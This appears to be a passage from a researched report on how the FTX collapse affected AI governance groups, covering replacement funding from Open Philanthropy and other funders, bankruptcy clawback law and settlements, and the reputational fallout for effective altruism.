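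GovAI had no listed award to lose, and its reserves were large for its size. Effective Ventures reported that GovAI planned to expand in the year to June 2023 by running its fellowship twice a year and starting a program of one-year research posts. The collapse threatened these plans mainly through GovAI's legal host, which had taken FTX money, and through its largest donor, which was reconsidering what it could afford.

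### Open Philanthropy's pause

Open Philanthropy was the only donor in the field that could have replaced the Future Fund on a similar scale. But Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that its available assets had lost almost half their value during 2022. Much of the loss came from a fall in the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company. Open Philanthropy still recommended over $650 million in grants that year, more than in any previous year, and expected to recommend over $700 million in 2023.

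As FTX was failing, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in its longtermist areas, which were AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, said that none of its money was invested in FTX but that it would now have many more applicants and could fund a smaller share of them. He hoped to set a new standard for grants within about a month. In the meantime, Open Philanthropy would honour its existing commitments, give its core grantees what they needed to avoid harmful disruption, and continue to make some urgent grants, especially small ones. These exceptions protected groups like GovAI better than groups that had relied on the Future Fund and were not yet core grantees of another funder.

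Readers disagreed about whether a higher standard was the right response. One urged Open Philanthropy to spend much more over the next year or so. Another pointed out that the Future Fund's projects had lost their money but not their people, ideas or vetting, so an extra dollar should now do unusually much good. Open Philanthropy could ask the fund's former staff which grants they were keenest on and start with those. A third reader argued that support from FTX did not prove a project was worth funding, and that some projects might never find another donor. For those, three months of money to help people move on might be better than another year of work. Much of the disagreement depended on whether new large donors would appear soon. If they did, a temporary increase in spending could keep good projects running until then. Otherwise, it would only delay their closure.

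### The higher bar

The pause ended around the turn of the year. On 30 January 2023, Karnofsky (2023) described the standard that had replaced it in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. Staff had ranked nearly all of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some made by the FTX funders, by asking which of any two grants they would keep if they could make only one. They divided the list into tiers and compared the cost of funding everything down to each tier with what Open Philanthropy could afford to spend in a year.

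To work out what it could afford, Open Philanthropy asked how much annual spending would use up the capital available for longtermist work in 20 to 50 years. If capital earns a real return of r a year and must last n years, annual spending as a share of the initial capital is r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n). With a 5 percent return, that is about 8 percent a year over 20 years and about 5.5 percent over 50. Open Philanthropy chose a spending level that could roughly double before reaching the 20-year rate, because it expected good opportunities to grow faster than its capital over the next few years.

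The new guidance was to fund everything in the top four tiers, and to fund the fifth under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate. By value, about 40 percent of the longtermist grants that Open Philanthropy had made in the previous 18 months would have reached the top four tiers, and about 70 percent the top five. Karnofsky took 55 percent as a reasonable single estimate of the share that would have qualified under the new guidance, and stressed that falling short did not make the other grants bad. Total longtermist spending was to stay level or rise, because so many more good projects now had no other funder. But Karnofsky expected Open Philanthropy to drop more existing grantees than usual, with enough notice for them to plan.

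Open Philanthropy did not publish the tiers. One commenter believed that it did not tell grantees their own tier either, which would have left a small group with little idea of how safe its funding was. Several organizations offered to make theirs public, and someone at Rethink Priorities agreed to this "even if the tier wasn't very good". Other readers thought a public ranking would cause too much confusion to be worthwhile. The tiers would also have shown how governance grants ranked against technical ones, which remains unclear. Governance grants may have ranked fairly well, since Open Philanthropy had for years wanted to fund more governance work than it could find.

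Another reader asked whether a horizon of 20 to 50 years was too cautious when many people now expected transformative AI much sooner. The objection is serious because a donor who expects the decisive period within ten years but spends on a 20-year schedule will reach it with much of the money unspent. But Open Philanthropy was also trying to keep its grantees from depending on money that might run out, as the Future Fund's just had. Karnofsky called the exercise "very messy" and expected to revise the result.

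Berger later gave a theoretical reason for the remaining donors to spend more. Where Open Philanthropy had no better data, it assumed that the benefits of funding a field grew with the logarithm of total funding. The value of one more dollar is then inversely proportional to that total, so halving expected funding doubles the good done by the next dollar. By this reasoning, the loss of the Future Fund made grants against catastrophic risks more attractive compared with grants for global health. The loss also meant that a project could be worth more than it had been a year earlier and still not get funded, because better projects had lost their donor too.

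### The call to FTX grantees

Soon after announcing its pause, Open Philanthropy invited applications from people affected by the Future Fund's collapse. They could apply if they had unpaid grants, if they had received money but wanted to set it aside in case they had to return it or felt they should, or if they had been expecting money from one of the fund's grantees. Some grantees, such as Longview, had received Future Fund money to give away, and the people expecting it might never have dealt with FTX at all.

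The application form was short, and it told one applicant to attach only what the Future Fund had already seen and to write nothing new. Open Philanthropy would judge these applications by the same standard as its other longtermist grants, taking some account of the value of continuity, and did not treat the Future Fund's approval as a reason to pay. It warned that it might turn down a sizeable fraction. It said it would try to answer non-urgent applications within six weeks, but might take longer if an application fell near a standard it had not yet settled. Someone in Kettnaker's position could easily have spent most of the time before a January deadline waiting for a reply.

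Open Philanthropy also let other donors help if they had at least six figures to give. They could contribute to its own effort or, if the applicants agreed, receive applications of a particular kind. A contribution would mostly have freed Open Philanthropy's money for other grants. A donor who took on applications directly might fund something Open Philanthropy would have refused, so this option was more useful to a group outside its priorities.

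The total that Open Philanthropy paid to FTX grantees is not public. About five months after the call, a reader asked for the number and total value of the resulting grants, but no answer appears in the thread. Open Philanthropy later published one part of the total, $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers. Some of the replacement money therefore helped people leave the work that the Future Fund had promised to support. Open Philanthropy recorded its grants to organizations separately, on pages that do not yield a total for the program.

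The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a much easier time than most. According to ARC's *Funding from FTX*, it decided not to spend its Future Fund grant, partly because it had hardly used the money and partly because other supporters were happy to replace it. ARC acknowledged that the choice was harder for groups that had already spent their grants and had poorer prospects of raising more. The Legal Priorities Project, which had apparently run on Future Fund money for much of 2022, seems to have been one of those groups.

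### Smaller funders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund normally made its grants in two rounds a year, too slowly for someone whose salary had just stopped. After the collapse, it advertised its faster Speculation Grants on the EA Forum. Volunteers with their own budgets could approve these for urgent requests between rounds, but they had only a few million dollars between them. Nonlinear, a small charity that supported AI safety projects, offered Future Fund grantees bridging grants of up to $10,000, enough to pay a researcher's rent for a few months but not to keep an organization running.

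The Long-Term Future Fund had been the natural place for individuals and very small projects to apply. From January 2022 to April 2023, it recommended $13.0 million in grants and paid out $12.16 million (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). It made 327 grants, averaging about $37,000. Ten of those 16 months came before the collapse, so only part of the money could have replaced funding FTX had promised. At the average monthly rate, the fund would have recommended about $5 million across all its causes in the last six months.

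Applications to the fund grew much faster than its money. It received about 35 a month in late 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. At the end of 2022 it raised its standard for grants to a level that would have ruled out 28 percent of those it had made earlier that year. By 3 July 2023 it had $992,871 in reserve, roughly what it had been spending each month that spring, and had put on hold the weakest 40 percent or so of the grants that still met its standard. It hoped to raise at least $10 million for the coming year.

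The fund's managers also had to reconsider how much to pay people. Oliver Habryka had been setting stipends about 30 percent below industry pay, a compromise between losing good researchers to companies and attracting applicants who mainly wanted the money. After the collapse, Habryka thought a great many good projects could no longer pay what they used to. Lower stipends would help the field survive a sudden loss of funding, but some talented people would leave, and Habryka was unsure which mattered more.

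Even with more money, the Long-Term Future Fund might not have done much for governance groups. A reader who worked with Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, complained under Karnofsky's post that the fund had ignored policy work. The reader also believed that Open Philanthropy's longtermist teams had never supported policy work outside the United States. Others corrected the second claim, pointing to GovAI and a recent health security grant in Australia. But the impression was common enough to need correcting, and it was discouraging for a group outside the United States like the Simon Institute.

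### The position by mid-2023

GovAI kept its reserves and its main donor. Rethink Priorities kept its staff but had to put off new projects. The Legal Priorities Project kept its staff at least into 2023, and its one traceable replacement grant covered about a seventh of what it was seeking. There is too little information to say whether anyone made up the losses of the Simon Institute, the Federation of American Scientists and Häggström. The sums were small. All the fund's awards with some connection to AI governance came to less than $4.4 million, and it had probably paid some of that before November 2022.

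The gap was much larger for longtermist work as a whole, which had received about 30 percent of Open Philanthropy's total giving through the end of 2022. If that share also held for 2022 alone, longtermist work got about $195 million that year, close to the $160–210 million that the Future Fund had committed by September. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy's giving to reduce catastrophic risks had not increased much in 2023, so the two funders' combined spending may have fallen by nearly half. The fall was probably somewhat smaller, because Open Philanthropy had been expanding its longtermist work quickly in 2022 and the Future Fund's figure includes investments and grants it never paid. Governance groups had received little of the Future Fund's money, but they now had to compete for funding with the groups and people who had received the rest.

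Most grantees who lost FTX money had to seek replacement funding from Open Philanthropy, either directly or through a fund it supported. Open Philanthropy was still a major donor to the Long-Term Future Fund, and Bergal, who chaired the fund, also worked at Open Philanthropy. The two organizations wanted to separate. According to Bergal and colleagues, Open Philanthropy offered a transitional arrangement in mid-2023, in which it would give $2 for every $1 the fund raised from small donors, up to $3.5 million. If small donors gave the $1.75 million needed for the full match, Open Philanthropy would provide two thirds of the resulting $5.25 million.

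Open Philanthropy also had too few grantmakers. Its grants to reduce catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the staff who made them only doubled. Berger later judged that it had hired too slowly to take up all the opportunities created by the surge of interest in AI. In 2023 it expanded this work mainly by hiring more grantmakers, and a governance group that had lost its Future Fund money had to wait for one of them to read its application.

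## Clawback: how bankruptcy law threatened grants already paid

Grantees who had received their money could not be sure of keeping it. FTX owed its customers billions of dollars, and the new managers of the bankrupt companies could try to recover payments made before the bankruptcy. Lawyers call this a clawback, and even an honest recipient can face one. John J. Ray III, who had replaced Bankman-Fried as chief executive, was famous for recovering money for the creditors of Enron and Nortel, as Reevely noted in *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K* (2023).

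### The claims open to the estate

The most serious threat was a fraudulent transfer claim, which doesn't require fraud by the recipient and sometimes doesn't require fraud by the payer either. Under section 548 of the Bankruptcy Code, the estate can recover a payment made in the two years before the filing if the company meant to "hinder, delay, or defraud" its creditors. It can also recover such a payment if the company got too little in return and was insolvent or in similar financial trouble at the time.

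A donor normally gets nothing back that it could use to pay its debts, so to recover a gift the estate mainly has to prove that the donor was insolvent. White reports in *Not just one bad apple* that the estate, in a later suit against Binance, argued that the FTX companies "may have been insolvent from inception" and certainly were by early 2021. The Future Fund opened a year after that, so if a court accepted the argument, every grant the fund had made with the companies' money would be at risk.

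The estate could also use state law to challenge older payments. Section 544 of the Bankruptcy Code lets it use claims that an ordinary unsecured creditor could have brought, and in most states creditors have about four years to challenge a fraudulent transfer. The longer period made no difference to the Future Fund's grants, which were all recent, but it mattered to charities that had taken money from Alameda in its early days.

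Preference claims cover cases where a failing company pays one creditor in full and leaves too little for the rest. Under section 547, the estate can take the payment back and share it among the creditors. The U.S. Supreme Court lists five conditions: the payment must benefit a creditor, settle a debt that already existed, come from an insolvent company, fall within 90 days of the filing, and give that creditor a larger share than it would otherwise have received. The law presumes that the company was insolvent during those 90 days, so the estate has less to prove.

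FTX filed on 11 November 2022, which fixes the dates.

| Claim | Earliest payment covered | What the estate must chiefly show |
|---|---|---|
| Preference (section 547) | 13 August 2022 | The payment settled an existing debt |
| Fraudulent transfer (section 548) | 11 November 2020 | Intent to cheat creditors, or insolvency and too little in return |
| Fraudulent transfer under state law (section 544) | About November 2018 in most states | Much the same as under section 548 |

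Under section 546, the estate had two years from the filing to sue, so grantees could expect to wait until November 2024 before they knew they were safe.

### Whether a gift can be a preference

A plain gift cannot be a preference, because a preference must pay an existing debt and the donor owes nothing. Bernstein, a bankruptcy lawyer, explains in *Preference Actions, Part 4* that the law does not define "existing debt", but that the common-sense meaning applies, so the company must have owed the money before it paid. Much of the early worry among grantees nonetheless concerned the 90-day window for preferences, and people who had received money after mid-August thought they were in the most danger.

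A grant is more like a debt if the fund had signed an agreement to pay it in instalments. Even then, section 547 exempts debts that both sides incurred and settled in the ordinary course of business, so the grantee could argue that the fund routinely paid grants on such terms.

The estate seems to have relied on fraudulent transfer claims rather than preference claims. In May 2024 it sued the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, and Lightcone, which supports AI safety researchers, over six transfers. Three of these were made after 13 August 2022, but the docket, in PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), lists the case under fraudulent transfer and "other" recovery, with no mention of preferences.

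Suppose the fund signed an agreement in June 2022 to give an AI policy researcher $100,000, and Alameda sent $60,000 that month and $40,000 on 1 September. Both payments fall within the two years before the bankruptcy filing, so the estate could seek the full $100,000 as a fraudulent transfer. It could also call the September payment a preference, on the theory that the June agreement had created a debt. The estate could not recover the same $40,000 twice, but the preference claim would let it rely on the presumption that Alameda was insolvent in September.

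The researcher could try to use that theory as a defense. Paying a real debt counts as value under section 548, so if Alameda owed the $40,000, it received fair value by paying it. The estate would probably answer that Alameda received nothing for its June promise, and that section 548 covers promises as well as payments. If the court agreed, the researcher would again owe $100,000.

### Defences available to a charity

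Hardly any grantee knew of the fraud, so the obvious defence was good faith. Section 548 protects a recipient who took money in good faith, but only to the extent that the recipient "gave value to the debtor". A landlord can point to the office the company used, but a researcher who spent a year writing about AI regulation may have done the public much good without giving FTX anything its customers could share. The argument that FTX got a better reputation in return is weak, since its good reputation had also helped it attract the deposits it misused.

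Churches had faced this problem decades earlier. According to *House Report 105-556*, some courts had let bankruptcy trustees recover donations because the donors had received nothing of equivalent value. One appeals court observed that churchgoers did not exchange their contributions for services. Congress responded with the *Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998*. It protects a gift to a qualifying charity if the gift is no more than 15 percent of the donor's gross income for the year, or if it is larger but fits the donor's usual practice.

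The act did little for FTX grantees because it covers only gifts by a "natural person", meaning a human being, and most of the money came from companies. Extending it to companies might not have helped much either, because the act doesn't protect against claims that the donor meant to cheat creditors, and the estate had plenty of evidence of fraud at FTX. A generous exemption would also let the owners of a failing company give its remaining money to causes they liked, leaving customers with less.

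### The FTX Foundation

Many grants came from the FTX Foundation, a Delaware non-profit. The foundation had not gone bankrupt, though accounts differ on this. The bankruptcy petition of November 2022 named more than 100 companies but not the foundation. Eighteen months after the filing, the estate was suing the foundation, which would make no sense if the foundation had been part of the estate. The PacerMonitor docket lists the foundation as a defendant and FTX Trading and Alameda among the plaintiffs.

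This protected grantees less than many of them hoped. Section 550 lets the estate recover money from later recipients as well as the first. If Alameda paid the foundation and the foundation paid a think tank, the estate could ask a court to undo Alameda's payment and then recover the money from the think tank. The Future Fund also paid grants through several entities. Some grantees seem to have received their money directly from Alameda or from North Dimension, a related company, both of which filed for bankruptcy.

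A later recipient has a somewhat better defence. Section 550 protects anyone who took the money for value, in good faith and without knowing that the estate could undo the first payment. Unlike section 548, it does not specify that the value must have gone to the bankrupt company. A think tank that had agreed with the foundation to produce a particular report could argue that the report was sufficient value. It is uncertain how a court would apply this to charity. The think tank's staff were much safer, because they had worked for their pay.

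The foundation's separate status also made preference claims harder to bring. Any debt to grantees was the foundation's, not Alameda's, so the estate would have had to look for an earlier debt between Alameda and the foundation.

### Holding the money or returning it

Grantees could spend the money and hope the estate would not reclaim it, keep it in the bank, or give it back. Open Philanthropy's lawyers gathered general information for charities affected by the case, and some groups hired their own bankruptcy lawyers. Lightcone interviewed lawyers for months, and they advised it not to answer the estate yet. It had spent or committed its FTX money by the time of the bankruptcy, so it could not simply return it.

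In December 2022 the estate gave an email address for recipients who wanted to return money. On 5 February 2023 it pressed harder, sending confidential messages to politicians and others who had received money from FTX or its former leaders (Schwartz, 2023). The request also covered "other recipients of contributions or other payments" (quoted in Kitco News, *FTX plans to claw back millions in contributions to politicians and charities*, 2023), a phrase broad enough to include any grantee. Recipients had until 28 February to return the money. The estate reserved the right to sue those who did not, and to charge interest from the day it sued (WTAM, *Bankrupt FTX Threatens to Sue Politicians Who Don't Return Donations*, 2023).

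Three days later the University of Toronto said it was returning its full $492,119 grant, which supported a website that collects researchers' forecasts of how well new social programmes will work. Reevely asked two other Ontario universities about their researchers' awards of $150,000 and $250,000, and neither would say what it planned to do. Stanford University promised to return about $5.5 million in donations, largely for work on pandemics, after the estate sued Bankman-Fried's parents in September 2023, according to Blockworks' *Stanford University to return FTX donations worth $5.5M*.

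Universities of this size could afford to return the money. For a small group, paying early could also be a financial mistake, because the estate might never sue or might settle for less. Giving the money to another charity would not remove the risk, since section 550 lets the estate recover the value of a payment even if the original money is gone.

### Whether the money belonged to FTX's customers

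The Alignment Research Center (ARC) did more than the law clearly required. It announced that its $1.25 million grant "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and that it would set the money aside until it could return it responsibly. ARC said it might change its mind if customers and creditors were unexpectedly repaid in full.

The argument for returning grant money is strong when a charity still holds it. FTX had taken its customers' deposits and could not repay them, and a charity's honesty does not give it a better claim to the money than the people who lost it. It also matters little whether a grant came from deposits or from FTX's legitimate trading fees, because once there was a shortfall, every dollar FTX had given away left a dollar less for repayment. An outsider argued more bluntly in the EA Forum post *If you received FTX grant money you should return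 it* that keeping the grants ratified the fraud.

It is harder to say what someone should do after spending a grant on a year's work. *Don't injure yourself by returning FTXFF money*, another Forum post, argued that grantees had a right to money for work they had done or were still going to do. If they could no longer do the work, they might return some of the money once it was clear that it would reach FTX's customers, but should keep enough to cover a month's search for a new job. This seems right for an individual who would have to repay a salary out of savings, but less persuasive for an organization with other donors. A commenter on Aceso Under Glass's *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* similarly distinguished charities from workers who had given fair value for their pay.

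The grantee who wrote that post had received $33,000, spent most of it on the intended work, and had about $6,000 left after the legal deadline passed. They concluded that keeping the $6,000 would be wrong even though nobody could demand it anymore, and that it should go to the victims or to another good cause.

The later repayment of FTX's customers complicates ARC's argument. In October 2024 the bankruptcy court approved a plan that valued customers' holdings at their prices on 11 November 2022 and offered most customers that amount with interest. Customers with claims of up to $50,000 were to get about 119 percent of their claims. By this measure customers were repaid in full, which met ARC's condition for reconsidering.

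Many customers disagreed, because they had owned coins rather than dollars. A bitcoin was worth about $17,000 at the filing and over $60,000 when the court approved the plan. Someone who had kept one bitcoin on FTX would receive about $20,000, roughly a third of the coin's price by then. Customers also sought money from firms that had worked for FTX. In May 2026 the law firm Fenwick & West, which denied wrongdoing, agreed to pay $54 million to settle claims that it had helped enable the fraud, according to The Block's *FTX's former law firm, auditor agree to pay $66 million* (2026).

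ARC returned its grant in 2024, after deducting legal and administrative expenses. By then, the money may no longer have helped customers. Their claims stayed fixed at 2022 prices however much the estate collected, so once it could pay those claims with the promised interest, further money might go to other claimants instead. ARC could not have known this when it decided to return the grant, at a time when customers faced heavy losses.

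### The Center for AI Safety

The estate's best-known inquiry into an AI group concerned the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. On 25 October 2023 the estate asked the court for a subpoena ordering the center to hand over information about at least $6.5 million that FTX had sent it in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). FTX made the payments from May to September, and the center had already rejected a request from the estate, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*.

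All the payments fell within the two years before the filing, so the estate could have challenged the full amount as a fraudulent transfer. Only those made from 13 August onwards could also have been preferences. But in its October motion the estate asked for information, not repayment, and did not accuse the center of knowing about the fraud.

It is unclear how the inquiry ended. The center may have settled privately, or the estate may have decided not to sue. The estate's claim lapsed in November 2024 unless the two sides settled, the estate sued in time, or the center agreed to a later deadline. The center stood to lose $6.5 million, but that amount cannot be counted as money the estate recovered.

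The Center for Applied Rationality also resisted. In November 2023 it asked the court to throw out a subpoena about its donations, Lever reported in *Effective Altruism Org Seeks To Quash FTX Subpoena* (2023). Six months later the estate sued it and Lightcone over roughly $5 million. Lightcone had tried to raise money for a settlement in 2023, but Open Philanthropy refused to contribute. In June 2024 the two groups and the estate agreed to extend the deadline for answering the complaint.

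### The Effective Ventures settlement

GovAI's legal host, Effective Ventures, paid back far more than any AI group is known to have paid. Cameron's *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (2023) reported that in late 2023 the estate asked the court to approve a settlement under which Effective Ventures' American charity would return more than $22.5 million. But Effective Ventures' *EV updates* gives a total of $26,786,503, which it describes as everything its two charities received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022.

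The two figures, $26,786,503 and $22.54 million, are consistent because the smaller one covers only the American charity's settlement. The UK Charity Commission, which had opened an inquiry into the British charity after the collapse, reported that the charity repaid $4,246,503.16. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, quoted this amount in *Habryka's Quick takes* and thought it contradicted the announced total. Subtracting the British repayment from the larger figure leaves almost exactly the smaller one.

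Effective Ventures repaid all the FTX money it received in 2022, but the estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million that the American charity had received in 2018 and 2019. Most of this earlier money probably dated from 2018. The estate would have found it harder to prove that Alameda was insolvent then, and claims to payments that old might have run into the four-year limits in state law.

The settlement did not use up GovAI's reserves. According to Effective Ventures, all the money came either from FTX originally or from donors who had agreed to its use for the settlement. Most of the FTX money in the American charity had been for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview, and about $750,000 had been for the Long-Term Future Fund. The settlement probably still left the wider field with less money. Some projects had presumably spent part of their FTX grants, and any donor who covered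 the difference was paying FTX's creditors with money that could have supported new work.

A settlement for the full amount suggests that Effective Ventures had weak defences or did not want a long public fight over money from a fraud, and probably both. When the estate asked the court to approve the American settlement, it acknowledged that people who had received grants through the charity might have defences of their own, and that suing many of the smaller recipients would cost too much.

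Effective Ventures announced the settlements together with a plan to break itself up. The Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and its other projects would become separate legal entities with their own leaders and staff, as GovAI also did. Effective Ventures expected this to take one to two years. It acknowledged that sharing a legal entity had made it easier to start projects, but the FTX case had made the drawbacks much clearer. Each project would need its own board and administrators, but would no longer be legally tied to another project's donors.

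### The deadline and the sums recovered

By May 2024 the estate had recovered about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without suing them, according to a court-appointed examiner's report quoted in *FTX Examiner Report* by Molly, a member of Open Philanthropy's legal team. The average recovery was at most about $1.4 million per non-profit. If the total includes the full Effective Ventures settlement, that one group of charities supplied about 38 percent of it. FTX had made more than 1,200 charitable donations. The estate's lawyers started with the largest and worked down, and concluded that pursuing the smallest would probably cost more than it recovered.

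Recipients of small grants still had reason to worry. Molly knew of many with grants under $50,000 who had received clawback letters, and nobody outside the estate knew how small a grant its lawyers would pursue. Molly also urged people to assume that FTX's lawyers would read their comments on the EA Forum. The advice was sensible, but it left grantees with little public information about what others in their position had paid.

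The estate's deadline to sue for the return of grants was in November 2024. Demand letters and negotiations did not extend it, so the estate had to sue in time or obtain an agreement to extend the deadline. White counted over thirty suits filed within a few days that month, several against non-profits and political committees. After the deadline, most other grantees were safe under American law, though groups outside the United States faced a remote risk because some countries allow more time for such claims.

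In July 2025, Law360 reported that FTX had agreed to drop six suits over about $28.75 million in donations to political groups. In January 2026, the trust that now collects money for FTX's creditors was still fighting over $650,000 that a former employee wanted to send to 1Day Sooner, a non-profit tied to effective altruism, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee’s Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026). That case concerned a bonus the employee claimed from FTX, not a grant the fund had already paid.

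AI governance groups probably supplied very little of what the estate recovered. The Future Fund's listed awards with some connection to AI governance totaled $4.365 million, including awards it may not have fully paid. Even if the estate had recovered all of that money, it would have been about 6 percent of the $70 million, and the true share could be close to zero. None of these recipients was a party to the suits and settlements described above, though one or more may have been among the charities that settled quietly.

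For two years, however, these groups could not know that. The Legal Priorities Project would have needed more than a year's spending in the bank to cover a claim for both its awards, plus enough to keep its staff. Rethink Priorities, a much larger organization, could have repaid its award without much danger.

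## The scandal and the standing of AI governance groups

Even governance groups that had taken no FTX money, and so usually had nothing to fear from the estate, could lose the confidence of officials, journalists and possible recruits who associated them with Bankman-Fried. On 15 November 2022, four days after the bankruptcy filing, Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, warned that AI safety could lose talented students as well as money if effective altruism fell into disrepute. Many researchers at the leading AI laboratories, and some of the billionaires who funded those laboratories, either belonged to the movement or shared its view that AI might cause human extinction. Governance groups relied on many of the same donors as AI safety and hired from the same circles, so they had reason to worry too.

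### How the blame could spread

The ties between FTX and effective altruism were close. According to *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in Radical Philosophy, MacAskill met Bankman-Fried, then a physics student, in 2012 and advised him to earn to give. 80,000 Hours later featured Bankman-Fried as an example of that career. Alameda's first employees and investors also came from the movement. Samo Burja's *What the collapse of FTX means* quotes Nishad Singh, FTX's director of engineering, recalling that "everything was EA to start with". By 2022 Beckstead was running the Future Fund and MacAskill was advising it, while both were trustees of Effective Ventures, GovAI's legal host.

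After a jury convicted Bankman-Fried in November 2023, the New Statesman (2023) was still asking how much MacAskill had known. Professional investors had put about $2 billion into FTX without noticing the fraud, so it is hard to blame charities for missing it. But some effective altruists said they had warned the movement's leaders about Bankman-Fried's conduct after a group of employees left Alameda in 2018. The leaders also had more at stake than the investors, because they had let Bankman-Fried benefit from their reputation.

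Other critics blamed the movement's ideas, because if a dollar spent on preventing extinction does enormous good, stealing that dollar might look worthwhile. MacAskill replied that anyone who had committed fraud had "entirely abandoned the principles" of the movement, and pointed to passages in which he and Toby Ord had warned against doing harm for a greater good. Kahn noticed that these warnings rested partly on the bad publicity such harm would bring, a reason that carries less weight with someone who expects never to be caught.

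David Morris's book *Stealing the Future* treats effective altruism as the cause of the FTX fraud. A reviewer for Lawfare thought Morris had failed to show that effective altruism was the main influence on Bankman-Fried. Even if Morris is right, his argument has little bearing on governance research, because what led one of the field's donors to steal doesn't affect the merits of a proposal to license powerful AI models.

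### The case that the money had gone to the wrong problems

Many people who worked on AI ethics had thought for years that longtermist donors were funding the wrong things. Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, made this case in MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), published on 17 October, more than three weeks before the bankruptcy. She found it "very strange" to conclude that the best way to do good was to work on artificial general intelligence. To her, this looked like an excuse for putting billions of dollars into a science fiction scenario while people were starving.

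Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, shared some of the longtermists' concerns but thought that a few funders with "a very particular ideology" were selecting, consciously or not, for ideas they already liked. In his view, researchers had to speak the funders' language to rise in the field and get grants.

The collapse of FTX added nothing to Gebru's argument, since the danger from advanced AI doesn't depend on whether a donor was honest. It did support Kemp's, because one man's fortune had changed the plans of a whole field within months, and its disappearance changed them again. *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, an article on the site of Georgetown University's GISME, argues that effective altruists had promised to discipline wasteful giving by the rich but had built a culture that left donors in control.

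The critics' complaint about money was weaker for AI governance than for AI safety as a whole. Grants with some connection to AI governance made up only about 3 percent of what the Future Fund had awarded by June 2022. The fund would otherwise have been more likely to spend this money on vaccines or student conferences than on auditing police algorithms. Talent and political attention are harder to share than money. Kahn reported that many critics wanted both talent and money to go to the harms of existing systems, and partly agreed with them. A senator's office has time for only a few AI bills in a session, and this competition for attention caused more trouble for governance groups in 2023 than the Future Fund's grants did.

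### The Flynn campaign

Bankman-Fried had already drawn political reporters' attention to effective altruism. In the spring of 2022, Carrick Flynn ran for the Democratic nomination for Congress in Oregon's new 6th district. Flynn had worked on AI governance, including at the Future of Humanity Institute, where GovAI began, but his campaign hardly mentioned AI and focused on pandemic preparedness and economic growth.

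Bankman-Fried paid for much of the advertising through Protect Our Future, a super PAC, which may spend without limit but may not coordinate with a candidate. By late April it had spent more than $7 million on Flynn, and no other congressional candidate had attracted half as much outside money, according to OPB's *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon's new congressional district* (2022). By the primary on 17 May, the figure had passed $11 million. Flynn conceded that night, trailing Andrea Salinas 41 to 19 percent in early returns (Willamette Week, *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas*, 2022).

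Many Oregonians disliked the money more than the candidate. MIT Technology Review reported that one called Flynn "Mr. Creepy Funds" and another suspected a Russian bot. Matt West, a rival candidate, complained to the Federal Election Commission that Flynn and Bankman-Fried were illegally coordinating. Flynn's spokesman told Michigan Public (2022) that the two had never met.

Justice Unites Us, a super PAC set up to support Asian Americans in politics, spent $846,000 on Flynn, who is white. Federal rules let it wait until after the primary to name its donor. Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn* (2022) then revealed that the donor was Protect Our Future.

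The Economist's *America's costliest House race and the ideology that made it so* presented the race as a drive to take effective altruism to Washington. Some people in politics probably first heard of the movement then, as the cause of a cryptocurrency billionaire trying to buy a seat for a stranger. Six months later, they learned where his money had come from. The FTX estate then wrote to politicians who had taken some of it, asking for it back, which gave them their own reasons to keep their distance from the movement.

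It is hard to tell how much Flynn's campaign in Oregon hurt AI governance groups. He lost, and voters had little reason to connect the campaign with AI. The more likely harm was that people in Washington would be reminded of the campaign whenever the movement's donors later tried to place people close to policymakers.

### The Charity Commission's inquiry

On 19 November 2022, Effective Ventures reported FTX's bankruptcy to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. Effective Ventures disclosed that the British charity held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates, and that two trustees had roles in FTX's philanthropy. The Commission opened a statutory inquiry on 19 December. Civil Society's *Commission probes charity backed by failed crypto platform* (2023) reported the following month that the regulator had seen no sign of wrongdoing by the trustees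 but was concerned about risks to the charity's assets.

The trustees had quickly set the FTX money aside, asked the National Crime Agency for legal protection in case they were handling the proceeds of crime, and kept the two conflicted trustees out of decisions about the bankruptcy. The Commission concluded in May 2024 that they had acted "diligently and quickly", and it took no action beyond giving formal advice. By then Effective Ventures had settled with the estate.

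The Charity Commission was more critical of how the charity had operated before the collapse. Its *Charity Inquiry* (2024) refers to the two trustees only as the chief executive of the FTX Foundation and an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. They were Beckstead and MacAskill, and both resigned as trustees during the inquiry. The Commission found that it was not always clear whether they were acting for the charity or for the foundation. Until October 2022 the charity had not required new trustees to disclose potential conflicts of interest, and it had given neither trustees nor staff formal training in recognizing them. It had not followed its own financial procedures as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

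These are serious weaknesses in a charity that handled so much money. But the Commission found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts of interest over FTX money, or that anyone had acted against the charity's interests. Effective Ventures (2024) described this as a finding of "no wrongdoing", which is fair regarding the FTX money but makes the report sound less critical than it is.

The inquiry also covered a safeguarding incident unrelated to FTX, which the trustees reported in February 2023. It involved a trustee and took place before that person joined the board. The trustees investigated, found no wider pattern within the charity, and revised their policies, and the individual resigned. People who thought less of Effective Ventures in 2023 may therefore have been reacting to this incident as well as to FTX.

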